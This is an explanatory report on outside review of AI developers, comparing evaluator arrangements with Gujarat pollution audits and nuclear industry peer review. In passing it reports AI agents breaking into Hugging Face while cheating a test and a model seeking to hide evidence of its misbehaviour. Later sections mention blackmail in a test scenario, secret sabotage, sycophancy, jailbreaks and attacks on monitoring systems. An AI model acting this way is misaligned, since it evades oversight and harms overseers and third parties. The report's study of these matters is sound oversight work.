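# When outside review of AI development works, and what gives reviewers leverage

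## What outside review of an AI project involves

Outside review of an AI project means that people who do not answer to the project's managers examine it and judge whether it is safe to continue, use or release. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, test their own models, and for some years they have also let in outsiders from nonprofit research groups, consultancies and government institutes. Below, "developer" means the company or group that builds the system, and "reviewer" means the outsider who examines it. They usually set the terms of the review in private contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the public rarely sees those terms, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

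The same authors give two reasons for not leaving review to the developer. Its staff may share assumptions that nobody inside questions, and it makes money by releasing models, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. British and American government institutes have already found safety issues in models before release, which the developers then addressed. The disagreement is over the terms of outside review, since developers accept the principle. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, lists protection against blind spots among the company's reasons for inviting outside tests.

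### What reviewers examine, and when

The familiar form of outside review is a test of one model shortly before its release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran such a test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, also includes several other kinds of work. In October and November 2026, METR reviewed two sections of an Anthropic risk report, which is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its current models are. Earlier that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI.

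Reviewers also investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and METR and Redwood documented what happened, as Tom's Guide recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other reviews examine the developer's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without fulfilling its purpose).

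A decision to train or release a model is harder to review, because the evidence lies in meetings and messages as much as in the model. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Transluce and OpenAI plan a second study in early 2027 that would include information on how test results inform release decisions. Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to examine the whole company, including its security, its governance and the models it uses only internally. A reviewer who tests a model in isolation can assess it correctly and still misjudge the risk.

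The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out two stages of assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer first measures whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, and then tests whether its safeguards work. Outsiders may join at either stage. Release is a poor deadline for this work. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control, points out that the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. A review in the week before launch would have come too late. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a sound conclusion can become outdated within days or weeks of release, because developers keep changing their systems.

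### Evaluations, audits and peer reviews

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. An audit uses non-public evidence to check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of a model or an organisation, and they grade audits by how much the auditor accepts without checking. Even an excellent evaluation may give outsiders no evidence of whether the developer keeps its promises.

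When people began to call METR an auditor, it replied that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, two models it had tested early on. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected its results to inform the decision to release the models. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen examples), and they never had its final version.

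The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes between confirmation and robustness. In confirmation, the reviewer checks the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, criticising their design, or examining the argument from results to conclusion. In robustness work, the reviewer uses different methods from the developer's. The forum concedes that a review based only on documents may reveal little about how safeguards perform under stress, because documents describe how the developer designed them.

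In peer review, people who do the same job elsewhere examine the project. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Peers know the work better than almost anyone, but they are also competitors and have an interest in how the whole industry looks.

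Auditors in other fields sort reviews by who carries them out. In a first-party review, the developer examines itself, even if it assigns the work to a separate team. In a second-party review, the reviewer has a direct stake in the developer, as when a large customer checks a supplier. A third-party reviewer is supposed to have no such stake.

### Five conditions

A reviewer is independent when the developer does not influence its selection, pay, career, methods or conclusions. A nominal third party can fall short of this standard, as Accenture does. Anthropic chose the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator (an outside reviewer who works inside the developer for a sustained period) and funds the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no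 other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits have looser ties to developers. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their products for free, shares a building with some of their staff, and has employees with close personal relationships at those companies. Some of these ties are probably unavoidable in such a small field.

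Access covers the models, documents, data, systems and staff that a reviewer may examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) split it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a second version labelled "railfree", and the raw chain of thought (the text a model generates while working towards an answer). That was generous by past standards, but METR wrote that no test of this kind could establish whether models were merely learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

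Capacity is the skill, staff and time a reviewer has to use the access it is given. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release but got four. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, reviewers often need 20 business days or more.

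A publication right lets the reviewer publish conclusions without the developer's approval. METR did not fully have this right when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, which readers learned only because METR chose to disclose it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, and METR said OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR also said OpenAI did not use that power to change the post's conclusions or tone.

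Stop power is formal authority to delay, halt or attach conditions to training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators seldom have it. The OpenAI nonprofit comes closer to having it. When the company restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments about its safety and security decisions, which Not For Private Gain calls the narrow domain where the nonprofit kept total control. These decisions include how quickly to resume training after an incident. The nonprofit could therefore block a decision to resume in principle, but it is hard for outsiders to assess a formal power that nobody has used.

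### Where leverage comes from

Leverage is anything that makes it costly for a developer to ignore a reviewer's finding. It has six main sources.

- Publicity. The reviewer publishes, and customers, employees, journalists and legislators react.
- Withheld money. Buyers, investors or insurers refuse to deal with a developer that fails a review or declines one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules.
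- Resignation. A reviewer who walks out in public tells everyone that something is wrong. The threat works once, and only if people had heard of the reviewer.
- Escalation. The reviewer takes the finding over the managers' heads, to the developer's board or to a regulator, who may be able to read what the public cannot.
- Stop power, which needs no audience.
- Legal penalty. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, with its attorney general citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A reviewer's findings can become evidence in a case like that.

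Reviewers need the right to publish if they are to use publicity as leverage. Financial pressure largely depends on that right too, because buyers and insurers can withhold money only in response to what they hear. A reviewer that can't speak publicly has to rely on escalation, any formal powers it holds, or leaving.

### How the conditions combine

A small model, devised for this report and filled with invented figures, shows how these things fit together. Take a problem that exists somewhere in an AI project. For a review to correct it, the problem has to lie within the review's scope (with probability *s*), the reviewer then has to see it (*d*), having seen it has to report it (*r*), and someone has to act on the report (*a*). Each probability assumes that the step before it succeeded, so the chance of correction is the product:

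*P*(corrected) = *s* × *d* × *r* × *a*

The agreement with the developer fixes *s*. Access and capacity mostly determine *d*, independence and the publication right determine *r*, and leverage determines *a*. Suppose the values are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168

None of the four numbers looks terrible, and yet about five problems in six go uncorrected.

Better access might raise *d* from 0.7 to 0.9, which lifts the result to 0.216. Stronger authority might instead raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.9, which lifts it to 0.302. The second change does more because *a* started lower and had more room to rise. A reformer who can ask for only one change will usually gain the most by asking for one that raises the lowest factor.

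But raising one factor can lower another. A developer that fears the reviewer's new authority may hide more by writing fewer candid documents, bringing more lawyers to meetings, and having engineers answer only what they are asked. If *d* falls to 0.4, the product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.173, and almost all the gain is lost. Below a *d* of about 0.39, the stronger reviewer corrects fewer problems than the weak one did.

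A reviewer's authority may conflict with candour, because people tell an adviser things that they would not tell a judge. METR seems to have a similar concern in mind in its GPT-5.6 Sol post. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, but also welcomes the chance to try out methods without the friction that formal oversight would add. OpenAI had shared internal incidents with METR, including attempts by the model to have evidence of its misbehaviour concealed. One friendly exchange does not prove that a more powerful reviewer would have been told less. The conflict also does not have to arise, because a reviewer can have authority over evidence as well as decisions. A reviewer who can demand records, interview staff in private and have concealment punished may raise *a* and *d* together.

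The model ignores false alarms and delays, treats trivial and catastrophic problems alike, and leaves out cases in which a developer quietly fixes a problem after a reviewer raises it privately. Its largest omission is that expecting a review changes developers' behaviour beforehand. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who anticipate outside scrutiny may invest in better safeguards earlier. With the original figures, review would correct about 17 of 100 problems. If the prospect of review prevents 20 of those problems, the reviewer corrects only 13 of the remaining 80 and looks less useful, but the number left uncorrected falls from 83 to 67. Counting the problems reviewers caught will miss this benefit, and will also miss the harm when the prospect of review leads a developer to keep awkward findings out of writing, as it can.

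### Why developers limit review, and why others distrust the limits

Developers have real reasons to limit outside reviewers' access. Anthropic and OpenAI feared in autumn 2026 that evaluators' staff would carry trade secrets to rivals, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work. Each outsider with access also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outside tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported that two testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended boundaries. The Frontier Model Forum notes that rerunning a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing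 power. If only some companies submit to audits, the careful ones bear the expense and delay while their rivals carry on.

Reviewers often need the same information that companies want to keep secret. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions (the removal of specified confidential information before publication). Even a redaction made in good faith can remove important evidence.

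This is why people distrust reviews done on the developer's terms. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company could in many cases approve each member of the team and choose which staff the team could speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors may ask to talk to other employees. That answer is fair but incomplete, because a developer that sets the scope and chooses the interviewees can lower *s* and *d* without refusing a question. The right to describe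 such limits in public at least lets readers discount the result. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that right as essential to its own agreement with OpenAI.

Reviewers also want to be invited back. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement calls, including which redactions it contested, and that it had sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change that.

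## Two experiments on pollution auditors in Gujarat

METR has admitted that its wish to stay on good terms with developers affected some of its judgements, but this doesn't show how large such distortions can get. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues (2013) measured a distortion of this kind in pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the auditors, then compared the auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions. In a second experiment, run over the same period with the same regulator, they changed how often government inspectors visited. A lottery decided which factories came under the new rules, so the researchers could attribute later differences to the rules rather than to the kind of factory.

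### Auditors whom the factories chose

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court saw that government inspections were failing and ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory in the study's category hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler stack, and sent their report to the factory and the regulator.

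The scheme had serious safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. A factory that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

All sides nevertheless thought the scheme worked badly. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and the factories that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a formal review. Industry then asked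 the High Court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator was not following up on the reports, but lost the case.

### What the reform changed

The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
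2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced repeat measurements of a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically ten days or so after the original visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

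Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of factories under the old rules, which showed how false the ordinary reports were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit and 19% in that band. If factories had simply been aiming just below the limit to save money on further cleanup, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too.

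Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut that share by about 80%. The average gap between audited and re-measured pollution had been 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the reform cut it by nearly 70%.

The same data show what share of violations reached the regulator. Under the old rules, the colleges found about 44% of readings over the limit while the auditors reported about 16%, so roughly one violation in three was reported. Under the new rules the figures were about 39% and 33%, or more than four in five. In the earlier model's terms, *d* × *r*, the chance that a reviewer both sees a problem and reports it, rose from about 0.35 to 0.86. (These are net figures, so any false alarms cancel out some of the missed violations.) It makes sense to combine the two factors because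 an auditor who never took a sample had no reading to conceal.

The improvement did not come from using better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when a lottery had assigned it to the factory. The researchers also compared each firm's readings with the colleges' measurements, using a much smaller sample. That difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

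### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions directly. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution, and the estimate depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them, since those factories had long records of violations and other samples from them also showed high pollution.

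The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and the regulator's files suggest they did so because a truthful report put them at much greater risk of severe penalties. When inspectors found a factory at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

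The reform also didn't get more factories to file audits. About 30% in each group filed none in the first year, despite the threat of closure, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty factories were among them.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment does not show which of the changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Repeat checks would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they would be unable to afford the measurements.

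Pay for accuracy may have made a difference. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when that pay began, though other things could have changed at the same time. The repeat checks also seem to have mattered. Auditors whose clients under the old rules had recently received a surprise check became more accurate at other factories under those rules, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

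The experiment therefore supports taking selection and payment away from the audited party while also checking the auditors' work. Citing it to show only that "the developer shouldn't pay the reviewer" claims more than it found. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, and they warn that over a longer period the people doing the checks might start colluding with the auditors. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the results persuaded Gujarat's regulator to issue new guidelines in January 2015 with random assignment, pooled or fixed fees and random checks.

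### More inspections, little change

The second experiment left the private auditors alone and increased visits by the regulator's own staff. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers doubled the inspection rate at a random group of factories and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. According to the description of the paper's replication data, inspectors cited these factories for violations more often, but the regulator did not penalise them more.

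The regulator was willing to punish factories, and in the year before the study it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of those audited. The researchers blame poor targeting of the randomly assigned inspections. The regulator saved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, and a factory chosen at random usually isn't one. The regulator targeted inspections much better when it chose the factories itself. Duflo and colleagues found that half the factories received less than one of these discretionary inspections a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. They estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

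The threefold figure is weaker evidence than the rest. The experiment randomised the extra visits, so it isolates their effect, but it did not randomise the regulator's discretion. To estimate the value of discretion, the researchers built a model of how the regulator and factories respond to each other, fitted it partly with the experimental data, and simulated what would happen without discretion. The figure therefore depends on the model being roughly right. They also found that discretion was useful even though the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

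Randomly assigning auditors therefore helped because it stopped factories from picking friendly ones, but randomly choosing which factories to inspect didn't help much because it kept the regulator from using what it already suspected.

### How far this carries to AI developers

The finding about how auditors are selected probably applies most widely, because it depends least on the details of pollution. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems across industries with AI in mind, warns that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit if the audited company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope, and if little happens afterwards. The old Gujarat scheme was close to this. It also certified its auditors, as did every case in *Outsider Oversight* where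 the audited party chose and paid its auditor. Certificates and rotation rules for AI evaluators may be worth having, but they did not stop auditors in Gujarat from making up readings.

Larger and more reputable audit firms might behave better, though some lawyers doubt it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the biggest online platforms to appoint independent auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative report on Google or Meta if it also audited that company's accounts. Accenture's existing business with Anthropic raises the same worry.

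Random assignment is harder to copy in AI. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat study's first year, more wanted to take part than the researchers could use, and any of them could do the job. AI has few qualified reviewers, and they aren't interchangeable, so a lottery could send a biology specialist to examine a company's computer security. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists this kind of mismatch among the risks of auditing, and proposes giving early access to a group of auditors whom the developer did not select. That keeps the important feature of the Gujarat reform without the lottery. An outside body that doesn't depend on developers could match reviewers to the task.

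Even then, the pool is so small that strict independence rules could empty it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many former employees of AI companies, those people could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while others lead the audit. They also propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better when an auditor needs a long time to learn how a company works. One advantage of a small field may be that its reviewers have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle but note that American financial auditing was highly concentrated and still needed regulatory oversight.

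The deeper problem with repeat checks is that AI reviewers have no method as settled as pollution sampling for most of what they judge. Two competent people who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers, so a large and consistent gap suggests the auditor is at fault. But two honest teams can disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon because one prompted it more skilfully. If reviewers' pay depended on agreeing with a second reviewer, their safest course would be to guess what that reviewer would say, and a reviewer who noticed something new would lose money.

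Checks could still work on narrower questions. A second team can rerun a test on a frozen copy of the model, or see whether the developer's logs match its claims. The economist Rahman made a theoretical case for secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues drew on this idea, but treated repeat measurements as a substitute for secret changes because pollution varies by itself. Rahman's approach may be more practical in AI, where a developer or government could plant a known flaw in a model and see which reviewers catch it. This would test skill and honesty together, but only for flaws that somebody had thought of.

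The Gujarat auditors' dishonesty was also crude. They spent three days a year on site and filed numbers they had not measured. An AI evaluator is more likely to drop an unflattering sentence or let a redaction pass, perhaps after months of working beside the people being evaluated. Some psychologists have argued that auditors this involved with a client cannot stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues showed that better incentives can overcome ordinary commercial ties, but they did not test ties that close.

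The effect of a review may also depend on who receives the report. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity and sometimes did, yet only the factories facing that penalty clearly changed. Many reviews of AI go to the developer and, if the contract allows, to the public. Publicity might partly substitute for a regulator's penalties, but neither experiment tested this. The second experiment suggests that simply requiring more reviews may not help much. Extra visits did little when nobody could direct them towards the worst cases, and AI reviewers face a similar limit when their contract fixes in advance which models and staff they can examine.

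## Peer review among nuclear operators and among AI companies

The Gujarat reform worked by putting distance between auditors and the factories they audited. American nuclear utilities have instead relied since 1979 on reviews by close peers, many of whom do the same job at another plant. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, alongside the government inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Anthropic and OpenAI carried out peer review on a much smaller scale in 2025, when they tested each other's models.

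### How INPO reviews a plant

INPO describes its current methods in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, most of it from members' dues. Utilities lend it roughly a third of its technical staff for 18 to 24 months and send hundreds more people each year for short assignments. These borrowed reviewers know the work well, but they expect to return to companies that INPO reviews.

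A plant receives a visit about every two years. A full peer review brings 18 to 25 people, and between full reviews the plant is visited by a smaller team, whose size depends on how well the plant has been doing. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, described a visit to the Nine Mile Point plant in New York in which 20 evaluators spent two weeks following jobs in every work group. Reviewers also watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, radiation protection, training and the conduct of managers. They compare what they see with INPO's written standards, which often go beyond the law, so a plant can comply with the law and still do badly in a review.

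The visit ends with a meeting that the utility's chief executive attends. The team presents strengths and weaknesses, and often adds impressions too subjective for a formal finding. The chief executive also learns the plant's overall rating, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as a level at which the margin of safety is substantially reduced. The written report that follows includes the utility's promises to fix each problem, and the next team checks whether the utility kept them.

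INPO and the utility keep the report confidential. Members also agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and they avoid bringing INPO's documents into lawsuits. These practices are meant to encourage candour, since an engineer will presumably say more to a visiting colleague if the conversation can't end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. In the first section's model, confidentiality should raise *d*, the chance that the reviewer sees the problem.

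Some powerful outsiders can still learn what the reviewers found. Members have told INPO to let the utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), see the evaluation reports. NEIL checks them for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

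At annual meetings, INPO's president also showed the chief executives every utility's ratings, by name, according to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the industry's belief that one more serious accident, at any plant, could turn the public and the government against all the utilities, so an executive with a poor rating was endangering the businesses of the others in the room.

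If a utility still won't act, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can't close a plant itself, but as a last resort it can suspend the utility's membership. INPO reported in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance.

### Peach Bottom

INPO had most of these tools in the 1980s, but for three years it failed to fix the problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The fullest record is a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a board committee at Philadelphia Electric, the utility that ran the plant. The utility's president forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin 1988).

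In December 1984 INPO's reviewers found that performance was declining. They told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers expected headquarters to undermine them if they did. INPO came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant its lowest rating, a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". The campaign group TMIA reports 431 shortfalls from that review, 141 of them in staff performance. The utility's managers were so defensive at the closing meeting that Pate sent the chief executive another letter about it.

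More warnings followed in 1986. INPO sent a team to check on progress, and Pate met the top two executives privately after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. In June the regulator, the NRC, imposed a $200,000 penalty for errors that it linked to operators' complacency, and its chairman later met the chief executive privately. In the autumn INPO saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

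Less than five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Witnesses in the utility's own investigation alleged that nearly every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. They also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

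INPO's visits had revealed the bad management but apparently not the sleeping. An announced two-week visit has little chance of catching an operator asleep on the night shift. Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had placed on the shifts in late 1986 to make the operators more professional, reported the sleeping to the utility's management. When that achieved nothing, they told the NRC.

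The closure did not immediately change the executives' minds. At the utility's request, INPO assembled a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the utility sent its plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with them. In the plan, the utility put most of the blame on the plant. The chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had found no deeper problem at headquarters. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the firm had found one, and that he had made this clear to the utility's top executives weeks before. Pate didn't accuse either man of dishonesty, but the episode shows how a client can misreport a reviewer's private conclusion.

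In August 1987 INPO briefed a board committee, at the committee's request, and said the approach to management had not changed and probably wouldn't. The NRC's commissioners heard the utility's case in public in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), a spokesman called the chairman's response the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from the chairman. INPO's reviewers returned that month and rated the plant 5 again. When they presented their findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

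In December the utility refused to let INPO read the interviews from the internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted. The interviews showed that the misconduct had been worse than the executives had told INPO. In a letter in January 1988, Pate called it "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held corporate management responsible. He asked the utility to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, and he supplied one for every member of the board.

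In his covering letter, Austin maintained that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted that senior management was responsible. He resigned soon afterwards. The NRC, meanwhile, would not let the plant reopen until its chairman, Zech (1988), was satisfied that there had been substantial changes at all levels of the company, and the first reactor did not restart until 1989.

INPO's diagnosis of the management was right from the start, so the failure came mostly from a low *a*, the chance that somebody acts on a report. The insurance link did not help much. Philadelphia Electric had told INPO in November 1984 to give NEIL its evaluations, so the insurer was entitled to see the 5 evaluations more than a year before the closure, yet Pate's chronology records no action by NEIL. The executives resisted private criticism until the regulator had cut off the plant's income. INPO was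 then useful because it could tell the board and the NRC that the executives' account of the problem was wrong.

Pate also thought that the utility was adding too many outside checks. The operators had resented the General Electric engineers, and he believed this had probably made the operators' conduct worse. He recommended cutting back measures that bypassed the ordinary managers and replacing managers who had failed. His warning about oversight that relieves managers of responsibility is reasonable, but without those engineers the NRC might not have heard about the sleeping for some time.

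### Whether it works, and the objection to secrecy

The industry's record has improved greatly. INPO reports that the typical American plant in the early 1980s ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran above 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns in a year. In its ratings for 2025, the NRC placed 90 of the country's reactors in its top category and the other five in the second, according to NucNet.

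Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused, because every American operator has belonged to it from the beginning, so there is no comparison group like the one Duflo and colleagues had in Gujarat. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a strong financial reason to keep their plants running. Rees credits INPO with a large part of the change but argues that its influence depended on the NRC's backing. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reached a similar view in 2011, when it urged oil companies to create their own safety institute to supplement government regulation.

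Peer review has also failed to prevent serious damage. In 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO calls this a defining moment for the industry and blames the plant's weak safety culture, which INPO's visits were supposed to examine. Its published account doesn't show whether reviewers overlooked the signs (a failure of *d*) or the utility ignored them (a failure of *a*). Outsiders would need the confidential reports to tell which happened.

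The main objection to the secrecy is that people who lived near Peach Bottom had no official way to learn that the industry's own experts had given the plant their worst rating. Antinuclear campaigners tried to get the files released. Some evaluations from 1982 and 1983, including those of the Browns Ferry and Hatch plants, became public after a freedom-of-information request (NRC, 2020). But when a group called the Critical Mass Energy Project sued for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled against it in 1992. The court held that the government could withhold such material if its supplier would not customarily make it public.

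INPO defended confidentiality by arguing that people would stop being frank if their words might be published. That is plausible, and many hospitals and airlines promise their staff confidentiality for the same reason, but Peach Bottom suggests the approach has some limits. Confidentiality may have encouraged ordinary workers to talk, but it did not make the executives candid, even with an organisation their own industry ran.

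### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

The exercise of 2025 reversed the bargain. Each company published what it found, but neither got far inside the other.

In June and early July, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale, and the testers used the same kind of interface as outside programmers. The only special arrangement was that each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models, because the filters would have blocked the tests. To avoid major misunderstandings, the companies exchanged results before publishing them on the same day in August.

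Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They had a version of Claude invent situations and play the users in thousands of long conversations. Claude also scored the replies, almost always without being told which model had written them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with requests about drug synthesis, bombs and planning terrorist attacks when their instructions encouraged it, and often a direct request was enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering or agreeing with users when it shouldn't, and this sometimes extended to encouraging apparent delusions.

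OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of the tests. In a fictional scenario that gave a model a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues had modified the scenario for these two models, and they warn against comparing the figures with those for others. They also report that Claude models succeeded at secret sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's. Most of that gap probably came from the testing software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between steps.

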